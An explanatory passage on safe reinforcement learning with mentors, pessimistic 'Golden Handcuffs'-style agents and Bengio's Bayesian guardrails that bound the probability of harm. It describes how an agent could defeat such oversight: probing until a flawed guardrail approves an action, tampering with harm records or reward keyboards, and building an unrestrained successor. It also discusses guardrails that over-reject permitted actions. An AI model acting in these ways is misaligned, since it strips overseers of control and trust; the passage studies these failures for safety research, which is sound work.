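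In a paper discussed below, Plaut and other colleagues suggest that an agent that doesn't know T can use a standard trick, which is to plan for a short run, then for one twice as long, and so on. This works for sublinear regret in many settings, but it doesn't seem to work for the total chance of catastrophe. If the mentor never fails, the agent's risk over a million steps can't be lower than its risk over the first thousand, and that earlier risk is the same however long the run turns out to be. A long first phase could keep the total risk below a chosen limit, but the risk would not go to zero as the run gets longer.

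### When actions change later situations

In the 2024 model, the regret compares the agent with the mentor on the same inputs. But a robot that takes a wrong turn may reach places its mentor never would have. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and irreversible actions. As with UCRL2, the regret compares total rewards on two separate paths, here the agent's and the mentor's.

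They assume that local generalization applies to the transition probabilities. If the agent takes an action that the mentor chose in a similar state, the probabilities of the possible next states are then almost the same as if the mentor had acted. The small differences add up over the run. Let R be a bound on the sum of the payoff gaps in the earlier model, for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. At any step, the probability that the agent is in a given set of states then differs from the mentor's by at most about R, so the agent loses at most about R in expected reward per step by being in worse states. If the rewards also satisfy local generalization, its own choice of actions costs at most another R over the whole run, which gives

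regret ≤ (T + 1) · R.

This step works because the agent never sees the payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them. A single run of the algorithm satisfies the bound for all suitable payoff functions at once, including those the proof constructs from the transition probabilities.

Since R goes to zero, the regret is sublinear. The final bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With ten features (n = 10), the exponent is 21/22, which is barely sublinear.

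A sublinear regret bound is more informative here than it was for survival, because the reward of every later step depends on whether the agent has entered a trap. Suppose the mentor always receives the maximum reward of 1 per step and the trap gives a reward of 0. If the agent's expected regret is at most 1% of T, the probability that it enters the trap at the first step is at most about 1%. But the bound limits this probability less tightly for a trap entered near the end of the run, or for one that gives nearly as much reward as the mentor receives while doing harm that the reward doesn't measure.

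### A mentor who makes mistakes

All these bounds compare the agent with its mentor, so they can't guarantee that the agent is safe if the mentor isn't. A mentor with a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per step has a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps, and an agent with no regret may do no better. If the mentor's chance of survival goes to zero as T grows, every agent has subconstant regret, including one that chooses at random. Plaut and colleagues reply that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

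They also assume that the mentor follows one fixed policy. A human doctor may give different answers to the same question on different days, and two doctors may disagree. In that case no policy on the agent's list fits all the answers, and the limit on mistakes is no longer guaranteed.

The agent may also copy a mentor's error. If a doctor wrongly tells it to wait, it can store that answer and use it for later patients with similar spots. The regret stays at zero because the doctor would have made the same mistake with those patients. Kosoy's result is stronger in this respect because its agent can improve on the mentor, but the result requires a mentor who never takes an unsafe action.

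### Similar inputs with different dangers

Local generalization fails if danger can change abruptly between nearby inputs. If waiting is safe for a 3 mm spot and fatal for a 3.1 mm spot, L must be at least 10 per millimetre. The bound on regret is then 500 times as high as with L = 0.02.

Without any limit on L, the agent can fail even when the class of policies is very simple. Suppose the mentor takes action 1 in one of 10 billion sections and action 0 everywhere else, and any other choice is fatal. With 100 million questions, the agent has at most a 1% chance of asking about that section. Over a trillion steps, about 100 inputs will come from there, so an agent that hasn't found the section will almost certainly make a fatal mistake, either by choosing action 0 there or by trying action 1 somewhere else.

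We could try to choose better features, such as ones that place X-ray spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart if the risk changes between them. Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent doesn't need to know these features or L, only to measure the distance from the present input to the nearest relevant stored one. However, measuring this distance correctly requires much of the same knowledge. For example, a medical assistant has to recognize that "10 mg per day" and "10 mg per hour" are very different instructions, although they differ by only one word. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

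Bayesian agents that ask for help use their posterior over possible worlds to decide when to ask, so they don't need a distance. But they need a prior that includes the true world or something close to it, and enough computing power to update it. The pessimistic agent in the next section is one of these agents.

### Choosing the class of policies

Requiring the mentor's policy to be in Π is a form of realizability. If the class contains only rules about the size of a spot, but the doctor also considers the patient's age, the agent may keep making mistakes however long it learns. Suppose that Hedge is wrong on 1% of a billion steps, with one feature and L = 1. By the argument above, each of these 10 million mistakes can add as much as one millionth to the regret, so the regret bound is 10, which is vacuous because regret can't exceed 1.

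A designer could choose a much larger class to be sure that it includes the mentor's policy, but the bound grows in proportion to d. If d were a billion, the bound would fall below 1 only after about 10^27 steps, even with a single feature and no constants or logarithms. The algorithm must also store a weight for every policy on its list. For d = 10 and a million steps with one feature, the list is guaranteed only to contain no more than about 10^56 policies.

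This assumption isn't always necessary. The method that splits intervals doesn't use a class of policies, and its bound only requires that the mentor's action doesn't change too many times along the range of inputs. But the method works for only one feature. The 2025 paper suggests that starting with recorded examples could help when there are many features, because the agent wouldn't need to cover the whole space with its own questions.

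### Learning without a mentor

A company with millions of agents may not have enough people to answer their questions. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with an option to *abstain*, which always gives a reward of 0. If the agent doesn't abstain, it commits, which means it follows an existing policy. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. It changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and it is positive at the origin, which represents the most familiar input.

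Liaw and Plaut show that such an agent must be cautious. If extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough to make the average distance from the origin infinite, an agent that always commits at the first step can have infinite expected regret. But caution isn't always enough. If every input is at distance T from the origin, a single commitment could lose nearly L·T, while always abstaining could miss T points of reward. The agent can't safely find out which applies, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

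Their algorithm always abstains on inputs farther than about ln T from the origin (13.8 for a million steps and 20.7 for a billion). It divides the region within that distance into small cubes, and commits in each cube until the results show that the average reward there is negative. Within the region, the algorithm is therefore optimistic, like UCRL2. It makes mistakes there, but because the reward at the origin is positive, no single mistake can lose much more than L·ln T.

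The expected regret grows roughly as T^((n+1)/(n+2)), plus the reward that the agent misses by abstaining outside the region. This total is sublinear if the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The algorithm must also be given L and the noise level of the rewards.

Abstaining also has to be safe, as it might be for a program that can decline to give a diagnosis. It isn't safe for a surgical robot in the middle of an operation or a car in fast traffic.

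In the model, even a very large loss can also be repaired if the run is long enough. A loss of 10,000 points cancels all the reward an agent could earn in 10,000 steps, but only 1% of what it could earn in a million. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this and suggest studying traps instead. A sublinear bound on the sum of rewards therefore does not rule out a catastrophe, however cautiously the agent explores.

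## A pessimistic agent that hands over in novel situations

Ebtekar and Cohen's "Golden Handcuffs" agent, from April 2026, treats any event that would be new in some simple way as the possible start of an enormous, permanent penalty. A mentor takes over when the agent gives this possibility too much weight. The agent's ordinary rewards are good, so it has a lot to lose, like an employee whose pay is too good to give up. The design needs no list of dangers and no measure of the distance between inputs, which would make the agent only as safe as the features it uses. It builds on AIXI, the ideal Bayesian agent from the section on regret, and on an earlier agent from Cohen and Hutter's (2020) *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*.

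### A prior made of coin tosses

A *universal prior* gives some weight to every computable world, and more to simpler ones. Each world is described by a program that reads the agent's actions one at a time and responds to each with an observation and a reward. The world's weight is roughly the probability of getting a program for it by choosing bits with coin tosses and running them on a computer that can run any program. A particular 100-bit program comes up with probability 2^−100, and a particular 101-bit program half as often.

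As the agent gains experience, programs whose predictions were wrong drop out, and the rest keep their relative weights. AIXI averages over the remaining programs. No computer can do this exactly, because no procedure can determine for every program whether it will produce another output or run forever without one.

The weights also depend on the computer, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. This matters little for prediction, because Leike and Hutter explain that changing the computer changes the number of wrong predictions about a computable sequence by at most a constant. AIXI's choice of actions has no such bound, and a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI in one room by making it expect something bad outside. Cohen's two designs use this kind of pessimism to make an agent safer.

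### The worst of the likely worlds

Cohen and Hutter's agent ranks possible worlds by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It scores each plan by its expected reward in whichever of these worlds is worst for that plan, then chooses the plan with the highest score.

Before each step, the agent also draws one world and one model of its mentor from its posteriors, and calculates what the modelled mentor would earn in that world. The real mentor acts if the result exceeds the agent's own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero.

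Suppose nobody has ever pressed a certain red button. Call this event E, and let μ be the true world. Among the worlds the agent considers is μ_E, which is identical to μ until someone presses the button and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until that happens, both worlds make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. As long as μ_E is one of the worlds the agent keeps, pressing the button has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent does something else or leaves the decision to the mentor. If w(μ_E) is the prior weight of μ_E, then

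Pr [ the agent is never the first to cause E ] ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E).

The randomness comes from the world and from the choices of the agent and its mentor. The guarantee can fail because a series of misleading observations may reduce the weight of the true world, and that of μ_E with it, until μ_E drops out of the set. The chance that the true world's weight ever falls to 1/c of its prior value is at most 1/c. (The posterior bounds on harm in the next section have to deal with the same risk.)

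If μ_E starts with a weight of 2^−150, keeping the failure probability to 1% requires β to be within 7 × 10^−48 of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the agent learns more about the true world before it makes decisions. If this raised the weight of μ to one half, and μ_E had 2^−50 times that weight, β would have to be within about 4 × 10^−18 of 1.

They also prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds its mentor's, and that its probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. But they don't establish how quickly either happens.

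### A penalty that never arrives

In Ebtekar and Cohen's design, the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also includes worlds that give a reward of −L, where L is a large number chosen by the designer. The agent values a policy by its expected discounted reward,

V = (1 − γ) · E[ r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + … ].

The discount factor γ, which is less than 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, the next 100 steps carry about 63% of the weight. At each step t, unless a mentor is already in the middle of an exploratory period, the agent proceeds as follows:

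1. With probability t^(−1/3), let a randomly chosen mentor act for a period whose length grows with ln t. This is how the agent explores.
2. Otherwise, calculate the highest expected value that any policy could achieve, averaged over all worlds in the posterior.
3. If this value is −1 or less, let a mentor act.
4. If it is above −1, take the best action. Ebtekar and Cohen call the rule that chooses this action the *optimizing policy*.

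Suppose the agent assigns probability p to every reward from now on being −L, and otherwise expects the maximum reward of 1 forever. Its expected value is then 1 − (L + 1)p, which is −1 or less if p is at least 2/(L + 1). For L = 1,000, a 0.2% chance of the penalty is enough for a handover. For L = 2^50, two chances in 10^15 are enough.

The agent averages over all the worlds instead of keeping only the most probable, so no world can drop out of this calculation through bad luck. The safety guarantee therefore doesn't need a δ.

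### Novelty as a short instruction to stop

Ebtekar and Cohen measure how new a moment is by its *stopping complexity*. Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017), in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, explain it with directions for a driver on a long road. "Take exit 412" requires about 9 bits. "Take the first exit after the first bridge" stays equally short no matter how far away the bridge is. But "take the last exit before the bridge" isn't allowed, because the driver can't yet see the bridge when it is time to turn.

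The stopping complexity of a moment in the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards is the length of the shortest program that reads the record from the beginning and halts at exactly that moment, without looking ahead. The moment when a simple event first occurs has a low stopping complexity, because a short program can read until the event occurs and then halt.

Stopping complexity comes from *Universal probability-free prediction* (Vovk and Pavlovic, 2016), which presents a theory based on Karl Popper's view that observations must be able to refute a scientific law. Vovk and Pavlovic represent a law as a set of forbidden records that a program can list. No forbidden record continues another, so each law can fail only once. "Nobody presses the red button" is such a law. A low stopping complexity means that a simple law has just failed.

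Such moments are rare. Andreev and colleagues prove that fewer than 2^n moments in any record have a stopping complexity below n, so at most 1,023 can have one below 10. Ebtekar and Cohen mostly work with the closely related *stopping probability*, the chance that a program written by coin tosses halts at exactly the present moment. These probabilities add up to less than 1 over the agent's whole life.

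An uneventful moment can also count as new. A short program can count to a million, so the millionth step has low stopping complexity even if nothing happens then.

### Why the agent never goes first

The safety proof builds a frightening world for every simple event:

1. Take any program p that has predicted the agent's record correctly so far, and any program q that halts at exactly the present moment. Combine them into a world that copies p until q halts and then gives a reward of −L forever.
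2. This world has made the same predictions as p up to now, so the agent has no evidence against it. Its weight is that of p, multiplied by 2^−|q|, where |q| is the length of q, and by 2^−b for the b bits of code that combine the two programs.
3. Add up the weights of all such worlds. If M is the stopping probability of the present moment, the agent must give at least a probability of 2^−b · M to a penalty that starts now and never ends.
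4. The expected value is therefore at most 1 − (L + 1) · 2^−b · M. If M is at least 2^(b+1)/(L + 1), this is −1 or less, and a mentor takes over.
5. The same calculation applies to each action the agent could take next. If an action would make M that large, its value is −1 or less. The optimizing policy acts only when its best action is worth more than −1, so it never chooses this one.

Let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that recognizes an event E. A few extra instructions turn this program into one that halts the first time E happens. The first occurrence of E therefore has a stopping probability of at least 2^−K(E), up to a constant factor. It follows that if

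L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C),

the optimizing policy is never the first to trigger E. The constant C is the same for all events.

This holds for every possible record, with no failure probability. It doesn't require realizability, because the proof concerns the agent's calculations, not how the world behaves. But the proof applies only to an agent that can perform those calculations exactly, which no computer can.

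### The price in handovers

Ebtekar and Cohen also limit how often the agent needs this protection. If the true world has prior weight w and never gives a negative reward, then over the agent's whole life

expected steps with a safety handover ≤ L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w).

Each handover of this kind is a false alarm, because the agent expected negative rewards with a discounted probability of at least 1/L and none came. This moves weight away from the worlds that predicted them. The total weight that can move is limited, because the agent always assigns its actual record at least w times the probability that the true world assigns it.

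Suppose γ is 0.99 and the true world has a 100-bit program, so that w = 2^−100 and ln(1/w) is about 69.

| L | Chance of a permanent penalty that is enough for a handover | Events covered | Bound on safety handovers, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2% | K(E) + C below 10 bits | 7 million |
| 2^50 | 2 × 10^−15 | K(E) + C up to 50 bits | 8 × 10^18 |
| 2^1,000 | 2 × 10^−301 | K(E) + C up to 1,000 bits | 7 × 10^304 |

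At one step per second, 7 million steps take 80 days, and 8 × 10^18 steps take about 250 billion years. These are upper bounds, so the actual number of handovers could be much lower. Ebtekar and Cohen also leave C unspecified, and its value depends on the choice of computer. If C is 10 or more, L = 1,000 doesn't cover any event.

The bound depends far more on the complexity of the event than on the complexity of the world. In this example, adding one bit to the program for the true world raises the bound by 1%, while adding one bit to the program for E doubles the required L and therefore the bound.

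We might hope that the large figures only reflect a loose proof, but a more general form of the safety result sets a minimum as well. The optimizing policy can cause the n-th occurrence of an event E only if

n · (log₂(n + 1))² > L / 2^(K(E)+C).

If L is a thousand times the minimum for E, mentors must therefore be responsible for at least the first 36 occurrences. The formula also applies to the trivial event A, "someone takes an action", which happens at every step. If L is just large enough to cover a catastrophe E, C cancels out, and the optimizing policy can't choose the n-th action until n · (log₂(n + 1))² exceeds 2^(K(E)−K(A)). If recognizing E takes 50 more bits than recognizing A, mentors have to choose roughly the first 700 billion actions, and if it takes 100 more bits, about the first 1.7 × 10^26.

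A hundred bits is about 12 characters of text. A program that recognizes a dangerous chemical reaction in a camera image would be far longer, so an agent with an L large enough to cover that program would remain under its mentors' control for any realistic lifetime. A smaller L might still prevent the catastrophe in practice, but this result would not guarantee it.

### Keeping up with the best mentor

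The agent must also be useful. No universal agent can in general learn to match one that knew the true world from the start, as *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also notes, so Ebtekar and Cohen compare their agent with its best mentor. They count the steps at which that mentor would do better than the agent by ε or more. For every ε > 0, the expected number of such steps among the first T grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). Their proof also bounds the sum of the squared shortfalls, and from this we can derive that ordinary regret grows at most roughly as T^(5/6).

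Both rates are sublinear, but the constants are enormous. With a single mentor, L = 1,000 and the same γ and w, the bound on the squared shortfalls is vacuous for the first 2 × 10^25 steps. The exploratory periods are less of a problem in the long run, taking up at most 7% of the first trillion steps.

The comparison starts again from the agent's current position at every step, as it does in asymptotic optimality, so only the safety result protects against traps.

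### A slow fuse

The safety result covers the action that completes an event, judged by the record at that moment. Suppose the agent lights a slow fuse and a building explodes an hour later. If E is "someone acts after an explosion has appeared in the record", a mentor takes control as soon as the explosion appears, so the guarantee holds even though the building has been destroyed. Ebtekar and Cohen still see value in this, because the mentor can limit further damage or shut the agent down.

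Preventing the explosion requires E to be "this action will probably cause an explosion". Cohen points out in a forum post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020) that causing something later is also an event, but that it may be harder to compute than the outcome itself. A program that recognizes such an action needs some knowledge of fuses and explosives, which makes K(E) larger and the required L exponentially larger.

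### Good surprises and borrowed mistakes

The agent doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad. A cure that no mentor could have found may be just as new as a poison, and the agent will avoid both. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more adventurous mentors if someone can formally verify that they are safe, but this brings back the difficulties of strict proof.

The agent can still surpass its mentor in familiar ways. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads earns 1 point and tails only half a point. Their agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. For complex tasks, they argue only informally that people often overlook patterns that their evidence makes 99% certain. Cohen concedes in his post that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human. In a reply,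 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah adds that it might always defer to the mentor and so be useless.

Both designs also require mentors who never cause the catastrophe themselves. The coin example shows that this is harder than it seems. Suppose E is the event that an observer watching the choices becomes 99% sure of a slight bias towards heads. E would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice, but it is certain to happen eventually under Cohen and Hutter's agent. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will almost certainly not trigger E itself. In most runs, then, the mentor triggers E with an ordinary toss, after the agent has chosen heads too often for a long time.

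A mentor who would be safe alone can thus complete something the agent has prepared. Ebtekar and Cohen recognize that each mentor inherits the results of others' earlier actions, and leave open how often a mentor can remain safe in that position.

### Tampering, approximation and successors

Pessimism might also discourage an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose an operator enters the rewards on a keyboard. The agent's experience is consistent with reward depending on the operator's satisfaction, but also with reward depending only on which keys are pressed. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which is true. Cohen and Hutter's agent would judge this plan by the first possibility, under which seizing the keyboard would displease the operator and lead to a low reward. They call this argument informal and warn that such reassurances need more rigour than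 the worries they answer.

Any version that a computer can run will have to approximate the calculation. Cohen and Hutter's theorem lets a designer consider only worlds and events that a program can compute within set limits of time and memory, but the resulting algorithm is still extremely slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate the universal prior well enough. But with L = 2^50, a handover can depend on a probability of two in 10^15, and a network that rounds such probabilities to zero would miss the handover. Cohen has suggested training an adversary to look for simple worlds that fit the past but make the agent's plan turn out badly. Like other adversarial training, this would protect only against the worlds the adversary finds.

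The optimizing policy plans as if no mentor will ever take over, so it has no direct incentive to prevent a handover. But Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the agent might build a successor without this restraint, and that a mentor who then takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor. The safety result would apply here if a short enough program could recognize the construction of a successor. It is doubtful that one could if the agent can assemble the successor from pieces of code that are each much like those its mentors have written.

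## A run-time bound on the probability of harm

The agent in the last section is safe because its designer builds pessimism into its planning. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate check that could work with any agent. Before each action, a *guardrail* calculates an upper bound on the probability of *harm*, defined as the action violating a safety specification, and rejects the action if the bound is above a chosen threshold. This is a form of guaranteed safe AI in which the verifier checks one action at a time instead of every possible situation in advance.

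The guardrail starts with a prior over hypotheses about the world and updates it as observations come in. Each hypothesis gives a probability of harm for the proposed action. The true hypothesis gives the true probability, but nobody knows which hypothesis is true, so the guardrail has to compute a number that is very probably at least as high as the true probability.

### Why an average can be too low

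Yoshua Bengio, who leads this work, gives an example in his talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*. A robot faces two doors, and two equally plausible theories fit everything it has seen. Under the first, people die if it goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the second, it gets cake on the left and nothing happens on the right. If the robot picks one theory at random and goes for the cake, it has a 25% chance of killing people. If it considers both theories, it goes right, because no one dies there under either theory.

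Averaging over the two theories is enough here, because it gives the left door a 50% risk. Averaging can fail when the theory that predicts harm has little weight. Suppose an agent wants to run a pump at high pressure, and the pipe is either sound, worn or cracked. The pump has completed ten runs at normal pressure without a leak. To get the posterior, we multiply the prior for each condition by the probability of ten runs without a leak in that condition (0.8^10, or about 11%, for a cracked pipe) and rescale the results to add up to 1.

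| Pipe | Prior | Chance of a leak in a normal run | Posterior after ten runs | Chance of a burst at high pressure | Posterior × chance of a burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60% | 1% | 82.5% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| Worn | 30% | 10% | 15.9% | 2% | 0.32% |
| Cracked | 10% | 20% | 1.6% | 50% | 0.82% |

The average risk is the sum of the last column, about 1.2%. A guardrail that compares this average with a 5% threshold would allow the action. If the pipe is cracked, the agent has a 50% chance of bursting it.

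Bengio and colleagues assume that one of the hypotheses is right, without knowing which. The highest probability of harm under any hypothesis is then a safe upper bound, but using it could rule out every action because of the least plausible hypothesis. Their method therefore looks for a plausible hypothesis that gives a high probability of harm.

### The theorem for independent data

Let w(h) be the posterior weight of hypothesis h, and r(h) the probability under h that the proposed action causes harm. The first method picks the hypothesis c with the highest product w(c)·r(c) and uses r(c) as its bound. In the pump example, c is the cracked-pipe hypothesis, so the bound is 50% and the guardrail rejects the action.

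The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the true hypothesis h\* has a positive prior weight, and that no two hypotheses make identical predictions about the data. With probability 1, there is then a time N after which

r(h\*) ≤ r(c)

for every action. The proof takes two steps. With enough data, the truth will have the highest posterior weight and keep it. From then on,

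w(h\*)·r(c) ≥ w(c)·r(c) ≥ w(h\*)·r(h\*),

where the second inequality holds because c has the highest product. Dividing by w(h\*) gives the result.

The theorem doesn't give a value for N, and before N the bound can be wrong. If a sound pipe had a 1.5% chance of bursting instead of 0.1%, its product would be 1.2%, higher than the cracked pipe's 0.82%. The guardrail would then use 1.5% as its bound and allow the action, even if the pipe was cracked.

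### The theorem for dependent data

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its observations are rarely independent. The second method ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining hypotheses gives. If w₀(h\*) is the prior weight of the truth and α < δ·w₀(h\*), then

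Pr [ for every time and every action: r(h\*) ≤ highest r(h) among the hypotheses kept ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The randomness comes from the observations, which the true hypothesis generates. The bound fails only if misleading observations remove the true hypothesis from the set. As in Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, the chance that the true hypothesis's weight, w(h\*), ever falls below δ times its prior value is at most δ. This is because 1/w(h\*) behaves like the price of a stock that never rises on average. If such a stock had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20 times its starting price, an investor could make a profit on average by buying it and selling if it reached that price.

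In the pump example, if the pipe is cracked, 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. With α = 0.0049, the guardrail keeps the cracked pipe in the set through 16 runs without a leak and drops it after the seventeenth. The bound then falls from 50% to the worn pipe's 2%, and the agent may use high pressure. A cracked pipe has a 2.3% chance of getting through 17 runs without a leak, which is within the 5% that δ allows.

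Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound, which divides the highest product w(h)·r(h) by δ·w₀(h\*). After ten runs, this gives 0.0082/0.005, or 163%, which is vacuous.

The bound holds for all actions at once with the stated probability, so the agent can search through any number of actions without weakening the guarantee. But the guarantee limits the risk of each action separately. If the agent takes 25 actions, each with an independent 10% risk of harm, the chance of causing harm at least once is 93%.

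### The price of a small prior weight

Nobody knows the prior weight of the true hypothesis, so a designer has to choose α for the smallest weight it might plausibly have. If that weight is 2^−100, which a prior might give to a hypothesis that takes 100 bits to describe, then α must be below 8 × 10^−33 for δ = 1%.

A set this inclusive contains hypotheses like the frightening worlds in the last section. One of them matches the true hypothesis but uses another 50 bits to specify that the next action will cause harm. Once the true hypothesis has nearly all the weight, this one still has about 10^−15, far above the cutoff, so the guardrail rejects the action. The guardrail can reject almost every action for similar reasons, however much data it has. Bengio and colleagues list this excess caution as their first open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

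Some excess caution may be unavoidable, as it was for the gatekeepers that check programs. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a similar limit for language models that can produce any finite text. If no algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

### An exploding slot machine

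Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, which the agent can see. A hidden rule determines which features add one point to the reward, and every reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if a reward exceeds a limit, which makes the machine explode. They set this limit at the average value of the best arm's expected reward, so the arms with the highest expected rewards are also the most dangerous, much as profit can conflict with safety.

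There are 1,024 possible rules, all equally likely at the start, so a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. The agent favours arms with a high expected reward but chooses partly at random. If the guardrail rejects every arm, the episode ends. Over 10,000 episodes for each setting, Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails at several rejection thresholds:

| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
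|---|---|---|
| True probability of harm, which a real guardrail wouldn't know | almost none at low thresholds, many at 10% | generally higher than with the average |
| Average over the posterior | none at low thresholds, frequent at higher ones | generally lower than with the true probability |
| Cautious hypothesis, independent-data method | few | low |
| Cautious set, dependent-data method, α near 0 | few | low, because it rejects almost every arm |
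| Same method, α near 1 | frequent, because it rarely rejects an arm | higher, until early explosions cut episodes short |

For intermediate values of α, the cautious set performed much like the average, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes with more. The experiment therefore shows a trade-off between safety and reward, but no clear advantage for the cautious method. The test suited the average because the simulation drew the hidden rule from the same prior that the guardrail used, which makes the average correct in the long run. The cautious bound should matter more when the prior gives too little weight to the world the agent is in, a case the experiment didn't test.

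The prior weight of each rule is 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005. For α above 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. At these higher values, the bound still held much more often than the theorem requires, but mostly for the less dangerous arms, where a mistake would have mattered less. For arms with a 50% chance of an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

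### If the truth is missing

Both theorems require realizability, and Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can happen without it. A coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, say 60% heads and 40% heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the odds favour one of the two false hypotheses by around 4 × 10^17 to 1. As the tosses continue, the learner switches between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other infinitely often.

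A missing hypothesis can also cause an error that more data does not correct. Suppose the pipe has a crack that opens only at high pressure. It leaks as rarely as a sound pipe in normal runs but has a 50% chance of bursting at high pressure. As normal runs accumulate, the guardrail assigns a higher probability to the pipe being sound, and its bound falls to 0.1%.

We could add the hidden crack to the list, with a prior weight one-sixtieth that of a sound pipe. The two hypotheses make the same predictions about normal runs, so the theorem for independent data no longer applies. The theorem for dependent data does, but the odds stay at 60 to 1 however many normal runs we observe. With a small enough α, the guardrail will reject high pressure until someone inspects the pipe. This is the right decision if the crack is a real possibility, but more data from normal runs will never make the agent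 more useful.

### More computation, and an agent that searches for errors

No computer can calculate the posterior exactly for realistic sets of hypotheses, so it must be estimated. Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that these estimates can converge to the true posterior as computing power increases, without requiring unlimited data. A guardrail of this kind could therefore become safer with more computing power, whereas most scenarios of AI catastrophe become worse as systems become more powerful.

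However, more computation reduces only approximation error. The cracked pipe's posterior weight of 1.6% is already exact, and further calculation won't reveal whether the pipe is cracked. Computation also can't add a missing hypothesis or correct a poor prior.

The cautious bound is harder to approximate than the average. If a program misses the cracked-pipe hypothesis, the average risk falls from 1.2% to 0.4%, but the cautious bound falls from 50% to 2%. A program that draws 100 hypotheses at random from the posterior has a 19% chance of missing the cracked pipe, and it would almost never find a hypothesis with a weight of 10^−15. Standard sampling methods move in small steps between similar hypotheses, so they can take impractically long to reach a plausible one that is very different. Bengio's group trains neural networks to predict where such hypotheses are from the pattern of those already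 found. This can speed up the search, but it doesn't guarantee finding all of them.

These errors are more dangerous when an agent can choose among many actions. Suppose all 10,000 possible actions are too risky, and the guardrail wrongly approves one in a thousand. An action chosen at random has a 0.1% chance of being approved, but an agent that tries them all will find about ten that are. The agent only has to keep proposing actions until one passes, which requires no intent to deceive.

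With an exact posterior, the theorem would rule this out, because it covers all actions at once. An approximation with a low average error does not rule it out. If more computing power reduces the guardrail's errors to one in a million but also lets the agent consider ten million actions, the agent can still find about ten that the guardrail misjudges. Bengio lists as an open problem how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

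Unfamiliar situations cause another difficulty. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio's group, proposes a guardrail for other AI systems and notes that a conditional probability is undefined if its premise has a probability of zero. If an agent's request concerns an action in a situation to which the guardrail assigns almost no probability, the answer may be meaningless. The paper proposes rejecting such requests, especially if harm could result.

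### What counts as harm

The theorems treat harm as a yes-or-no event to which each hypothesis can assign a probability. Developers could describe harm in ordinary language, without an exact definition, and let different hypotheses interpret the description differently. If it were unclear whether "do not damage the plant" covers wear that shortens a pump's life, the cautious bound would use the stricter reading as long as that reading remained plausible. But the guardrail still needs data that are informative about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a process for obtaining them to future work.

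The records of harm may also be wrong. Bengio and colleagues compare two hypotheses, one in which the data show whether harm has occurred and one in which they show whether someone has recorded it. As long as the records are accurate, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so the data can't distinguish them. With a small enough α, the guardrail will very probably keep both. If the first hypothesis counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can then block the agent's first attempt to tamper.

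This protection weakens after the first failure. If a pipe bursts and the record shows no harm, the observation fits the second hypothesis better and reduces the weight of the first. Repeated failures could push the first hypothesis out of the set, and the guardrail would then accept harmful actions as long as the record stays clean. Honest record-keeping mistakes would have the same effect as tampering.

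### LawZero's predictor

Bengio now pursues this research at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where he is scientific director. Its main project is the *Scientist AI*, a system that estimates probabilities without pursuing goals of its own and that LawZero plans to use as a guardrail for other AI systems. The 2024 theorems assume that the guardrail reports its posterior honestly, but a neural network trained to estimate harm might learn to underestimate it in a way that serves some hidden goal. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to show that this is unlikely in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

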